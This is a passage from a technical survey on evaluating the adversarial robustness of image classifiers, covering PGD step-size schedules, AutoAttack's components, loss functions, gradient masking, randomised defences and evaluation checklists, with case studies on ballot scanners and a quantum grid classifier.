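where A is the area under the curve for the attack, A* is the area when all tested attacks work together, and A₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds. A score of 100% means that no other attack found a smaller change for any image.

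The table gives L∞ scores averaged over five CIFAR-10 models. BIM, by Kurakin and colleagues, is a fixed-step attack that starts from the original image.

| Attack | Source of the code | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted | Original | 97.6% |
| Auto-PGD | Original | 97.5% |
| Auto-PGD | AdvLib | 96.2% |
| BIM | Foolbox | 94.6% |
| PGD | AdvLib | 93.2% |
| PGD | ART | 88.2% |
| Auto-PGD | ART | 77.5% |
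| FGSM | Five libraries | 62.9% |

Cinà and colleagues point out that no top-ranked attack for any norm uses a fixed step size, and conclude that shrinking the step helps. The ranking alone can't establish this, because the attacks also differ in their losses and default settings. The original Auto-PGD's advantage over BIM came mostly from one model, whose defence obscures its gradients. Auto-PGD scored 93.2% on that model and BIM 83.5%, but on the other four models Auto-PGD was ahead by only about 1 point on average. On ImageNet, targeted Auto-PGD scored 99.2%, BIM 98% and the best untargeted Auto-PGD 97%.

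The choice of code mattered more than the choice between fixed and adaptive steps. ART's version of Auto-PGD did worse than every library's ordinary PGD. Cinà and colleagues found that ART runs five random starts by default, while the original code and AdvLib run one. The extra starts use up the allowed passes before the search reaches smaller perturbation budgets. ART's default may be sensible for a test at a single ε, so the low score is partly a result of the benchmark's rules.

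In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues report that AdvLib's version of Auto-PGD scored 97% on ImageNet, while the original scored 39.1%. AdvLib uses the scale-free margin loss by default and the original used cross-entropy, but they did not test whether this caused the gap. When the Torchattacks version received images in batches, it made one forward pass and computed no gradients, so it averaged only about 61%. In a test with one image at a time, it tied for the top score of 98.5%. They therefore advise practitioners to audit an attack's code before using it to judge a model.

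Most of the best attacks in the benchmark normalise the gradient or take its sign. Only a few use momentum or Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate.

### Random steps and preset schedules

Varying the step size at random is a simpler alternative to Auto-PGD. *WITCHcraft* draws a separate step size for every coordinate at every iteration, uniformly between 0 and 2a, so the average step size is a. The rest of the attack is ordinary PGD with a random start.

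Random step sizes break the cycles that trap a fixed-step attack. In the earlier example with a peak at 5, the coordinate alternated between 4 and 6 with fixed steps of 2. With random steps between 0 and 4, it can move from 4 to anywhere between 4 and 8, and will sometimes land very close to the peak. But while some of an image's numbers land near their best values, others overshoot, so the image doesn't settle as it would with shrinking steps.

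The table compares random and fixed steps on the two adversarially trained networks that Mądry and colleagues released.

| Dataset and number of steps | Fixed steps | Random steps |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 | 47.04% | 45.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 45.29% | 45.20% |
| MNIST, 100 | 92.52% | 91.68% |
| MNIST, 500 | 91.91% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, 20 steps of random size achieved most of the gain that fixed-step PGD got from ten starts of 20 steps each, which left accuracy at 45.21%. By 100 steps, the advantage of random step sizes had almost disappeared. *WITCHcraft* nevertheless states that its lead widens with more steps, based on plots that average several trials. Its table doesn't support this for CIFAR-10, and on MNIST the lead grew by less than 0.1 points.

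Part of the advantage also comes from comparing against PGD with an untuned step size. In a separate 40-step test on CIFAR-10, tuning the fixed step strengthened ordinary PGD, and the two attacks stayed within about half a point of each other across the range of step sizes. Random steps helped more consistently on MNIST, where they beat fixed steps at every size tested.

Auto-PGD appears to be the stronger of the two methods. In Croce and Hein's tests, a single 100-iteration run reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 90.57%, further than 500 random steps did. But random steps are easier to add to existing code because they need no checkpoints or record of progress.

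Other attacks set the whole step-size schedule in advance. *PGD-Imp* (2024) borrows learning-rate schedules from training and scales them so that the steps add up to exactly ε. If the attack starts from the original image, it then cannot leave an L∞ budget and doesn't need to clip to it. The attack is designed to make changes that people won't notice, and in one test it succeeded on 99.9% of images with a largest change of about 1/255.

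The same schedule is a poor choice for measuring robustness at a given ε because, like the ε/T rule described earlier, it lets the attack move just far enough to reach the edge of the ε-ball, with no distance left for changing direction. Auto-PGD has far more room to change direction, since its steps add up to about 76ε over a 100-iteration run even if it halves the step at every checkpoint.

### What the four parts of AutoAttack add

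A better step size helps only if the attack is climbing a useful loss. AutoAttack therefore combines Auto-PGD with attacks that search in other ways. It runs four attacks in a fixed order and passes on only the images that have survived so far:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for one run of 100 iterations.
- Targeted Auto-PGD with the scale-free margin loss, for 100 iterations towards each of nine wrong classes. These are the classes with the highest scores on the original image.
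- A targeted version of FAB, the attack described earlier that looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. It also runs for 100 iterations towards each of nine classes.
- Square Attack, which changes random square regions of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 evaluations of the model and no gradients.

Croce and Hein also ran each attack alone. The table shows the accuracy left on five models with L∞ budgets.

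| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, extra unlabelled images | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| CIFAR-10, bilateral adversarial training | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| CIFAR-10, penalty on input gradients | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| CIFAR-10, network with discontinuous outputs | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
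| MNIST, the 2017 network | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

Targeted Auto-PGD was the most dependable of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack on any deterministic model tested, while each of the others trailed by at least 59 points on some model. Combining the attacks can lower accuracy further than any one of them alone, because they succeed on different images. On the bilaterally trained model, accuracy was 2 points lower under all four together than under the best single attack.

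Melis and colleagues measured what each part adds when the attacks run in sequence. The table shows two of their four models, one of which has a defence that obscures its gradients. Each forward or backward computation through the model counts as one pass.

| Attacks run so far | XCiT-L12, accuracy | XCiT-L12, passes per image | Obscured gradients, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 59.7% | 195 | 35.7% |
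| And targeted Auto-PGD | 58.2% | 1,262 | 24.4% |
| And FAB | 58.1% | 2,848 | 24.4% |
| And Square Attack | 58.1% | 5,755 | 13.5% |

On XCiT-L12, the last two attacks took more than three quarters of the passes and caused one more misclassification among 1,000 images. They added none on the two other models without obscured gradients. Melis and colleagues conclude that the two versions of Auto-PGD are enough for such models.

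FAB contributes little partly because it runs after both versions of Auto-PGD and receives only the images on which both failed to fool the model. Skipping Square Attack is riskier. That attack lowered accuracy by 11 points on the model with obscured gradients, and an evaluator testing a new defence doesn't know beforehand whether its gradients are useful. Skipping attacks to save computation is therefore reasonable for repeated tests of a familiar kind of model, but a first evaluation of a new defence should include all four.

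## Failures that no step size repairs

If a bad step size makes a defence look too robust, changing the step size usually exposes the error. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), including an ensemble of networks trained to differ from one another. The ensemble's original evaluation used ten steps of ε/10 and measured 48% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size lowered the accuracy to 26%, and taking 250 steps lowered it to 10%.

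On other models, measured robustness is far too high at every step size because the gradient itself is faulty. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) still lists faulty gradients, along with weak attacks and badly chosen settings, as a cause of substantial overestimates.

### How the cross-entropy gradient disappears

With zᵢ for the logit of class i and pᵢ for its probability, the cross-entropy loss for the correct class y is −z_y + log(Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)). Its gradient with respect to the image is

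∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summing over the wrong classes i.

A step along this gradient lowers the correct class's logit with weight 1 − p_y and raises each wrong class's logit with weight pᵢ. The wrong classes' probabilities sum to 1 − p_y, so all the weights are close to zero when the model is almost certain of the correct class.

In exact arithmetic, this would not weaken a sign step, which ignores the size of the gradient. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision, with about seven significant digits. If the correct class's logit leads the others by more than about 17, p_y rounds to exactly 1 and the first weight becomes zero. If it leads by more than about 100, the wrong classes' probabilities are too small to store and also round to zero. The whole gradient and its sign are then zero, so the image doesn't move.

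Ordinary training encourages large leads. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) proves that no finite logits minimise the cross-entropy loss on a training image, because a larger lead always lowers the loss further.

A CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 81.30%, and its accuracy under attack in the earlier test was 78.94% at every step size. Croce and Hein found that almost all the entries in its gradient were zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made many of them nonzero and the attack much stronger.

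Rescaling the logits doesn't always expose most of a defence's weakness. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence by Pang and colleagues that replaces the usual training loss. The network's largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%, whereas the division by a million described earlier exposed nearly all of the weakness in that case. The network assigns an image to whichever of several fixed points is nearest to the image's internal features. An attack loss that moved these features directly towards each wrong class's point lowered accuracy to below 0.5%.

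The evaluation code can also destroy the gradient. The code for another defence, which combined many networks, applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and a second logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues suspected rounding errors in this chain because the reported accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget large enough to turn any image grey. They removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to a margin loss. This lowered accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from a reported 57% to below 20%, and targeted attacks with restarts brought it below 5%.

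Tiny but nonzero gradients cause trouble only if the attack doesn't take the sign of the gradient. One defence's own version of PGD omitted this step, and it succeeded on 8.5% of images with cross-entropy and 32% with a margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues say results with the two losses usually differ by a few percentage points at most, so a large gap is a good reason to inspect the code.

### Losses based on score gaps

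The margin loss is the best wrong class's logit minus the correct class's:

max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y.

The gradient of the margin loss is ∇zⱼ − ∇z_y, where j is the wrong class with the highest logit. The weights are always 1 and −1, so high confidence alone cannot make them vanish. The loss is also positive exactly when the model is wrong, so an attack that keeps the image with the highest margin loss can't replace a misclassified image with a correctly classified one.

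The margin loss still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits ratio, the scale-free margin loss in AutoAttack:

−(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The table compares the three losses for a model with four classes, of which the first is correct.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | Ratio |
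|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1, 0) | 0.15 | −2 | −0.50 |
| (500, 300, 100, 0) | 0 after rounding | −200 | −0.50 |
| (5, 4, 1, 0) | 0.33 | −1 | −0.25 |
| (4, 5, 1, 0) | 1.33 | 1 | 0.25 |
| (5, 3, 0, −1) | 0.14 | −2 | −0.40 |

Multiplying the logits by 100 makes the cross-entropy vanish but leaves the ratio unchanged. In the last row, lowering the third-highest logit raises the ratio loss from −0.50 to −0.40 without bringing the model any closer to an error, so an attack using this loss can waste some of its budget.

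The next table gives the results of Croce and Hein's fixed-step test, described earlier, for each loss. It includes a discontinuous network by Xiao and colleagues, discussed below.

| Model and loss | ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon, cross-entropy | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.94% | 40.22% |
| Atzmon, margin | 40.37% | 40.28% | 42.30% | 40.22% |
| Atzmon, ratio | 57.45% | 51.99% | 44.62% | 40.22% |
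| Pang, cross-entropy | 85.72% | 85.73% | 85.67% | 0.00% |
| Pang, margin | 1.88% | 0.54% | 1.42% | 0.00% |
| Pang, ratio | 1.94% | 0.47% | 1.75% | 0.00% |
| Xiao, cross-entropy | 36.32% | 36.03% | 34.19% | 18.50% |
| Xiao, margin | 35.77% | 35.53% | 34.04% | 18.50% |
| Xiao, ratio | 37.74% | 36.33% | 33.46% | 18.50% |

On the first two models, changing the loss removed nearly all of the overestimate, which no change of step size had done. The ratio loss did worse than the plain margin loss on the Atzmon model, perhaps because of the weakness described above. Across all the models, however, the margin loss was at most 5 points better than the ratio loss and up to 21 points worse.

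The failure can be harder to notice when some gradients remain. An adversarially trained version of the Pang model had 80.89% clean accuracy and about 56% accuracy under cross-entropy PGD at every step size, which looks normal for a robust model. Switching to the margin loss lowered the accuracy under attack to about 44%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 43.48%.

### Attacking one wrong class at a time

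With the margin loss, an untargeted attack tries to raise the logit of the highest-scoring wrong class relative to the correct one's, even if no allowed perturbation can make the model predict that class. Suppose an attack can change one pixel value by δ, where δ is between −8 and 8. Wrong class A's logit minus the correct one's is 0.5δ − 5, and wrong class B's is −δ − 5. Class A's difference peaks at −1, when δ = 8, so the model never predicts class A. Class B's reaches +3 at δ = −8, so the model can be made to predict class B. From any positive starting point, class A has the higher logit of the two, so the attack increases δ to 8 and fails. A random start therefore succeeds half the time, and at least one of two random starts succeeds 75% of the time. An attack that always raises class B's logit relative to the correct one's succeeds from any starting point.

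Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, use an example of this kind to argue for one run per wrong class, each maximising z_t − z_y for its target t. They prove that this always finds the worst allowed change if the logits are linear functions of the image within the budget, because each run then maximises a linear function, which has no local maxima below the global one. In a million random linear models with three classes, two ordinary runs found 96.16% of the possible errors, but only 92.39% when just one wrong class was reachable. Robust models tend to have few reachable classes, so an ordinary attack on them is most likely to pursue a class it can't reach.

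The gain from targeting each wrong class depends on how close to linear the network is. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of 2017, 180 tuned runs of ordinary PGD left 44.51% accuracy, while 20 runs towards each of the nine wrong classes left 44.05%. On the matching MNIST network, which behaves less linearly, the ordinary attack was slightly stronger, leaving 88.21% accuracy compared with 88.43% for the targeted attack.

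The gain is much larger on some other defences. Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of Auto-PGD with the ratio loss on 36 combinations of model and budget outside MNIST, and the targeted version was stronger on 35. On the sensible adversarial learning model, robust accuracy had stayed at or above 51% at every step size tried with cross-entropy. The untargeted ratio loss reduced it to 48.41% and the targeted one to 35.93%. The targeted attack also used more computation (nine runs instead of five), but Gowal and colleagues found that extra restarts of an ordinary attack hardly helped on their CIFAR-10 models.

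In the targeted ratio, Croce and Hein replace z₍₃₎ in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits. With the original denominator, the ratio would always equal −1 for a correctly classified image whose target is the third-highest class, so its gradient would be zero.

On ImageNet, attacking all 999 wrong classes would take too long, so evaluators target only those with the highest scores. Targeting only these classes can still change how networks rank. Gowal and colleagues found that two ImageNet networks were about equally robust under targeted attacks, although one had looked more robust under ordinary PGD.

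### Probability margins and alternating losses

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, define the margin on probabilities instead of logits, as pⱼ − p_y. Its gradient is

p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + pⱼ · ∇(log pⱼ),

a weighted mix of the untargeted cross-entropy gradient and a targeted one. On 29 leading RobustBench models, PGD with this loss left accuracy 0.03 to 1.56 points lower than with the best of cross-entropy, margin and ratio.

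The full probability-margin attack spends its first 25 steps only raising pⱼ or only lowering p_y, and the remaining 75 on the margin between them. In each stage, the step size shrinks from 2ε towards zero. The attack's result was within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's on every model, and it took about 3% of the running time on CIFAR-10. Adding targeted Auto-PGD made it slightly stronger than AutoAttack on all 29 models, in a quarter of the time.

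However, these models all have useful gradients. The formula shows that the probability margin's gradient also vanishes when p_y rounds to 1 and pⱼ to 0, so this loss would probably fail on the Atzmon model, as cross-entropy does. It works well for quick tests of familiar kinds of model, but it can't replace a loss based on logits in the first test of a new defence.

Using several losses within one run is a simpler improvement. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switches from one loss to another partway through. On one ImageNet network, accuracy under attack was 29.50% with cross-entropy alone, 27.32% with the margin loss alone, and 25.64% with both. In tests by Xie and colleagues, an alternating attack beat plain PGD with the probability margin on 28 of 29 models, which suggests that much of the strength of their full attack comes from its stages.

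### Models whose scores jump

A gradient can be far from zero and still mislead the attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposed a network designed to invalidate the gradient. Each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are the largest, which makes the class scores jump.

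Suppose the loss falls by 1 for every unit that a pixel value rises, but jumps up by 3 at the end of each unit. Over ten units the loss rises by 20, yet its slope is −1 everywhere except at the jumps. PGD therefore lowers the pixel value at any step size, which is the wrong direction. Comparing the loss at two points several units apart would give the right direction.

Square Attack makes such comparisons without using gradients. On the Xiao model, it left 20.44% accuracy at its usual settings, while PGD left 33% to 38% with every loss and step size in the table above. With ten starts and 10,000 model evaluations per start, Square Attack left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, so even AutoAttack's 18.50% was a large overestimate of the model's robust accuracy.

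Tramèr and colleagues attacked two other networks of this type, with reported accuracies of 13.1% and 50.0%. At each of 100 steps, they estimated the overall slope by averaging over 20,000 random points around the image. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% and 0.16%. They call the method finite differences, but their printed formula averages ordinary gradients. The difference matters when the loss has jumps, because averaging ordinary gradients in the example above would still give −1.

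On a discontinuous model, a plot of the loss during the attack will jump up and down even when the steps are very small. Steps that are too large can cause the same pattern, but in that case smaller steps reduce the jumps. Tramèr and colleagues found several discontinuous jumps within a change of 0.1% to the input.

When a model's gradients are noisy, PGD may find an adversarial example by chance and lose it at the next step. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients* attacks such a model on five images. Accuracy was 100% when the attack returned its last point, 60% when it returned the best point it had found, and 20% when it averaged gradient estimates from 300 nearby points at each step. Five images are too few to estimate accuracy, but they illustrate how much the attack's design can affect the result.

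If a gradient-free attack beats PGD, the gradients are almost certainly at fault, but they may be at fault even when PGD does better. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) cites Square Attack's weaker result as confirmation that its model doesn't mask gradients. But Square Attack was also weaker than PGD on the sensible adversarial learning model, where accuracy was 61.30% under Square Attack, 58.24% under cross-entropy PGD with steps of ε/4, and 34.22% under AutoAttack.

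### Models that make random choices

Some defences behave differently each time they classify an image. ME-Net, for example, discards random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. The same image then gives a different gradient on every pass, which is easy to check and which a bad step size cannot cause. The usual remedy, known as expectation over transformation, is to average the gradient over n passes before taking its sign:

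g = (1/n) × Σₖ ∇L(x′, y; rₖ),

where rₖ stands for the model's random choices on pass k.

Suppose the noise in one coordinate's slope is normally distributed, with a standard deviation ten times the true slope. The table shows how far the coordinate moves in the right direction on average, ignoring clipping.

| Steps | Passes per step | Chance that a step goes the right way | Average net movement |
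|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of ε/4 | 1 | 54% | 0.2ε |
| 100 of ε/40 | 1 | 54% | 0.2ε |
| 10 of ε/4 | 100 | 84% | 1.7ε |
| 1,000 of ε/40 | 1 | 54% | 2.0ε |

Under the 2.5ε/T rule, taking more, smaller steps doesn't help, because the wrong steps still cancel most of the right ones. Larger steps add random movement, which is about 0.8ε in the first row, much larger than the progress of 0.2ε. A long run of small steps can average out the noise by itself, but only if the total travel is ten times the usual amount and the true slope stays the same along the way, which it often doesn't in a deep network.

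Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net with 200 steps of PGD. Averaging 40 gradients at each step lowered its accuracy from 35% to 15%, and that of an adversarially trained version from 50% to 32%. Gradients have to be averaged during the attack. The evaluation of another defence, which mixes each image with random others, instead averaged the final perturbations from several failed attacks and reported about 57% accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues computed each step's gradient through the mixing, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% reported for the same network without the defence.

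The number of passes needed varies widely:

- *DRIFT* (2025) found that accuracy on its randomised defence fell by about 19 points at a budget of 8/255 when the attack averaged 20 passes instead of 5. A third of that drop came between 10 and 20 passes, so 20 may still be too few.
- *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found five passes much better than one for attacks that transfer between models, but ten only marginally better and far slower.
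- On the model with feature-level smoothing, averaging made the attack no stronger at all.

An evaluator can keep doubling the number of passes until the accuracy stops falling.

Randomised models also make it harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues found one that misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. With a 5% error rate, an attack that stopped at the first misclassification would succeed on 99% of images within 100 steps even if it never changed them. Croce and Hein instead classify each finished image five times and average the results. They also found that cross-entropy did better than the ratio loss in all nine of their tests on randomised models. They explain that cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class, which makes an error more likely the next time the model classifies the image.

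Gradient-free attacks work poorly against randomised defences, because random variation between forward passes makes it hard to identify which changes help. Croce and Hein averaged 20 passes before accepting each change in Square Attack, but it still left 78.61% accuracy on a randomised ensemble with 82.39% clean accuracy. On the same ensemble, Auto-PGD with averaged gradients left 48.81%.

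## Running, checking and reporting an evaluation

An evaluator rarely knows beforehand whether a model has useless gradients, uses randomness or would fail under a longer attack, so it makes sense to start with a fast attack, run slower and more varied attacks on the images the model still classifies correctly, and test the attacks along the way.

### The order of the attacks

Before running any attacks, the evaluator should write down the threat model: the norm, the budget and its units, the valid input range, and what the attacker knows. Even when the attacker has the usual white-box access, the defender may keep some values secret. Carlini and colleagues accept this only if a value is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the model. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet both conditions, but a fixed secret vector added to the model's output does not, because an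 attacker can recover it by comparing the actual output with the expected one.

The rest of the procedure is a loop:

```
remaining ← test images that the model classifies correctly
for each attack, cheapest first:
    run the attack on the remaining images
    reload each altered image; check its size, range and predicted class
    remove the images on which the attack succeeded
upper bound on robust accuracy ← remaining images / all test images
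```

An image counts as robust only if every attack has failed on it. A reasonable sequence is:

1. PGD with cross-entropy, using 20 steps of ε/4 from one random start.
2. PGD with 100 steps or more, at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε.
3. More random starts, at the step size that worked best.
4. A loss based on score gaps, first untargeted and then aimed at each wrong class.
5. A gradient-free attack such as Square Attack.
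6. An attack adapted to the defence.

AutoAttack covers most of steps 4 and 5. On a deterministic model, the evaluator can try any number of settings on the same test images and keep the strongest attack result for each image. On a model that makes random choices, the evaluator needs to classify each successful adversarial example repeatedly, as explained earlier.

Removing images once an attack has succeeded on them saves time, but it makes the attacks hard to compare, because each later attack runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed. The evaluator should therefore also run every attack in full on a fixed sample of a few hundred images, and use that sample for the checks below.

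### Adapting the attack to the defence

Existing attacks and their default settings suit the models researchers developed them on, and may fail on a new defence for reasons unrelated to robustness. Tramèr and colleagues began each re-test by reading the paper describing the defence and looking for reasons it might still be vulnerable.

Components without a useful derivative, such as JPEG compression, are a common obstacle. Some evaluators remove the component, attack the simplified model and test the resulting images on the complete one. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) flags this mistake when an altered image fools the simplified model but not the complete one. The usual remedy is to run the real component in the forward pass and treat its derivative as 1 in the backward pass. Rounding, for example, has a slope of zero almost everywhere, but its output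 roughly follows its input, so a slope of 1 gives the attack a much more useful gradient. Carlini and colleagues recommend this substitution for components whose output stays close to their input.

A new attack also needs testing. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) warns that adapted attacks can contain bugs. Carlini and colleagues suggest running a new attack on a model that others have already broken, and on the defended model with parts of the defence switched off. For example, if the defence relies on randomness, the evaluator can fix the random numbers. If the attack fails even on these easier targets, the attack itself is probably faulty.

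### Checks and what their failure means

Most of these checks compare the attack with a result that must hold for any model.

| Check | Likely causes of failure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy reaches zero with an unlimited budget | Useless gradients, too little total travel, a clipping error |
| Accuracy never rises as ε grows | A search that gets stuck or depends on luck |
| PGD fools more images than FGSM | Too little total travel, masked gradients, the wrong iterate returned |
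| Gradient attacks beat random and gradient-free search | Masked gradients |
| The code returns the best iterate | A fault in the attack library |
| Doubling the steps barely lowers accuracy | Too few steps |

With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace an image with any other, so robust accuracy must be zero for any model that predicts more than one class. Carlini and colleagues point out that a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same grey. The model predicts the same class for all of them, so its robust accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. The step size has to grow with the budget in this test, since 20 steps of 2/255 cover less than a sixth of the range. An attack that passes the test may still be weak at small budgets, where adversarial examples are harder to find.

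True robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, so if measured accuracy rises on the same images, the attack missed adversarial perturbations at the larger ε that it had found at the smaller one.

If PGD does worse than FGSM, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for a single image. The loss should rise on most steps. If it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

For random search, they suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes on each of about a hundred images. Random search is so inefficient that even one success where PGD failed shows that PGD could do better. Other gradient-free attacks are stronger, so the evaluator should compare them with PGD image by image. They should succeed on very few images where PGD fails. This check reveals little about models that make random choices, for the reasons given earlier.

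Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in Torchattacks, like the versions in Foolbox, CleverHans and ART described earlier, returned only the last image of a run. To fix this, they wrap the attack in code that records every iterate and returns the best one. They also found that AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails. This doesn't affect the attacked model's measured accuracy, but it makes the attack look weak if the evaluator then tests the returned images on a second model.

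To test whether a run has converged, Pintor and colleagues divide the improvement in the best loss so far over the last ten steps by its improvement over the whole run. They treat a ratio of 1% or more as a sign that the attack stopped too early. For example, if the best loss rose from 0.2 to 3.0 by step 90 and to 3.1 by step 100, the ratio is 0.1/2.9, or 3.4%, and the attack needs more steps or larger ones. The ratio is undefined if the loss never changed, which is one reason to check the gradient first.

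Their two gradient checks run before the main attack and need only a small sample of images. The first flags an image if its gradient is zero or the code cannot compute it. This check would miss a gradient with a few nonzero entries among thousands of zeros, so counting the zeros is safer. The second tries 100 random changes to the image, each with an L2 length of at most 0.001. If the loss differs from its original value by 10% or more on average, the gradient is probably too noisy to follow.

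*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct test, which modifies the defended model so that adversarial examples certainly exist and then runs the evaluator's attack on it. If the attack finds none, the search must be at fault. The test could have identified 11 of 13 weak evaluations in peer-reviewed papers. Passing it is weaker evidence about the attack than failing it, because the planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones.

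Passing every check rules out only known faults. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and Croce and Hein found that researchers who tried to follow it could still evaluate their models badly.

### Ballots that seemed impossible to attack

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) attacked models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Their attacker prints the ballots and alters blank bubbles so that the scanner counts them as votes. Under their assumptions about how voters respond to a rejected ballot, an attack that succeeds on only 10% of the altered bubbles could reverse a two-point margin in a race that 12% of voters leave blank.

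The models had ordinary training and no defence. The table shows the accuracy of three of them on 1,000 images, half filled and half blank.

| Model | Attack and loss | ε = 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | PGD, cross-entropy | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| ResNet-20 | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20 | Auto-PGD, margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
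| SimpleCNN | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| SimpleCNN | Auto-PGD, margin | 100% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16 | Auto-PGD, margin | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack with cross-entropy fails the unlimited-budget check. With a budget of 255/255, PGD could have replaced a filled bubble with a blank one, yet the ResNet-20 still classified about 16% of the images correctly. Two of the models also became more accurate as the budget grew. The test has to extend to an unlimited budget because the VGG-16 curve would have looked normal if it had stopped at 64/255.

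The cause was the rounding problem described earlier. For one filled mark, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so far apart that the gradient rounded to zero. In a separate test on SimpleCNN, 498 of 500 filled bubbles and no blank ones had a zero gradient at the first step. This matches the roughly 50% accuracy at which the attack on that model stalled. On the ResNet-20, 179 of 1,000 images had a zero gradient, close to the 16.6% that PGD never fooled. Breaking down the surviving images by class would have revealed the pattern on SimpleCNN.

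A second ResNet-20, trained only on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles, failed the comparison with FGSM. Three iterative attacks left its accuracy at 100% at every budget, while FGSM lowered it to 50% at 64/255 and to zero at 255/255. All 1,000 images had a zero gradient at PGD's first step, but that alone can't explain the difference, because FGSM should not have moved them either. The FGSM code may have computed its loss differently, since its results almost match those of the margin loss, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

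Mahmood and colleagues also printed and scanned altered blank bubbles, then passed them through a denoising network before classification. With a budget of 16/255, VGG-16's accuracy on these bubbles was zero before printing and 100% after denoising. The attack did not account for the printer or the denoiser, so part of this apparent robustness may come from the attack not being adapted to them.

### A quantum classifier that passed every check

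Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, audited a small quantum classifier, simulated on ordinary computers, that detects false data in measurements from a power grid. They attacked it with ten steps of PGD and with SPSA, which estimates the slope from loss values instead of computing a gradient. They ran four checks on one example for each of 50 combinations of random seed and model version:

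- PGD with 40 steps and 20 times the largest tested budget must fool the model.
- SPSA must not reach a higher loss than PGD.
- The loss must not fall as the budget grows.
- PGD must reach a higher loss than a random change.

All 50 combinations passed, but the third check could hardly fail. At each budget, the code also considered the best attacks from smaller budgets, so the reported loss could only stay the same or rise. Carrying attacks forward is legitimate and tightens the robustness estimate, but it hides an unreliable search. Friedewald and colleagues therefore also kept the separate PGD runs, where the loss rose consistently in only 35 of 40 cases. They acknowledge that they used no random restarts and that stronger attacks could lower the accuracies they measured.

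None of the four checks could detect two problems in the threat model. The first was that the initial evaluation used the wrong label for some examples. The attack added false data to clean measurements as well as to measurements that already contained some. "Attacked" was then the right answer for both, but the evaluation counted it as an error for the measurements that had been clean.

The second problem was which unit to use for the budget. One part of the model shrinks its inputs before encoding them. With the same budget on the physical measurements, accuracy averaged over all budgets was 39.5% with this part and 35.9% without it. When Friedewald and colleagues instead matched an upper bound on the change reaching the encoder, the version without it had 53.9%. Both units are valid, but switching between them reverses the ranking of the two versions, so anyone comparing such models has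 to state where they measure the budget.

### Two models, stage by stage

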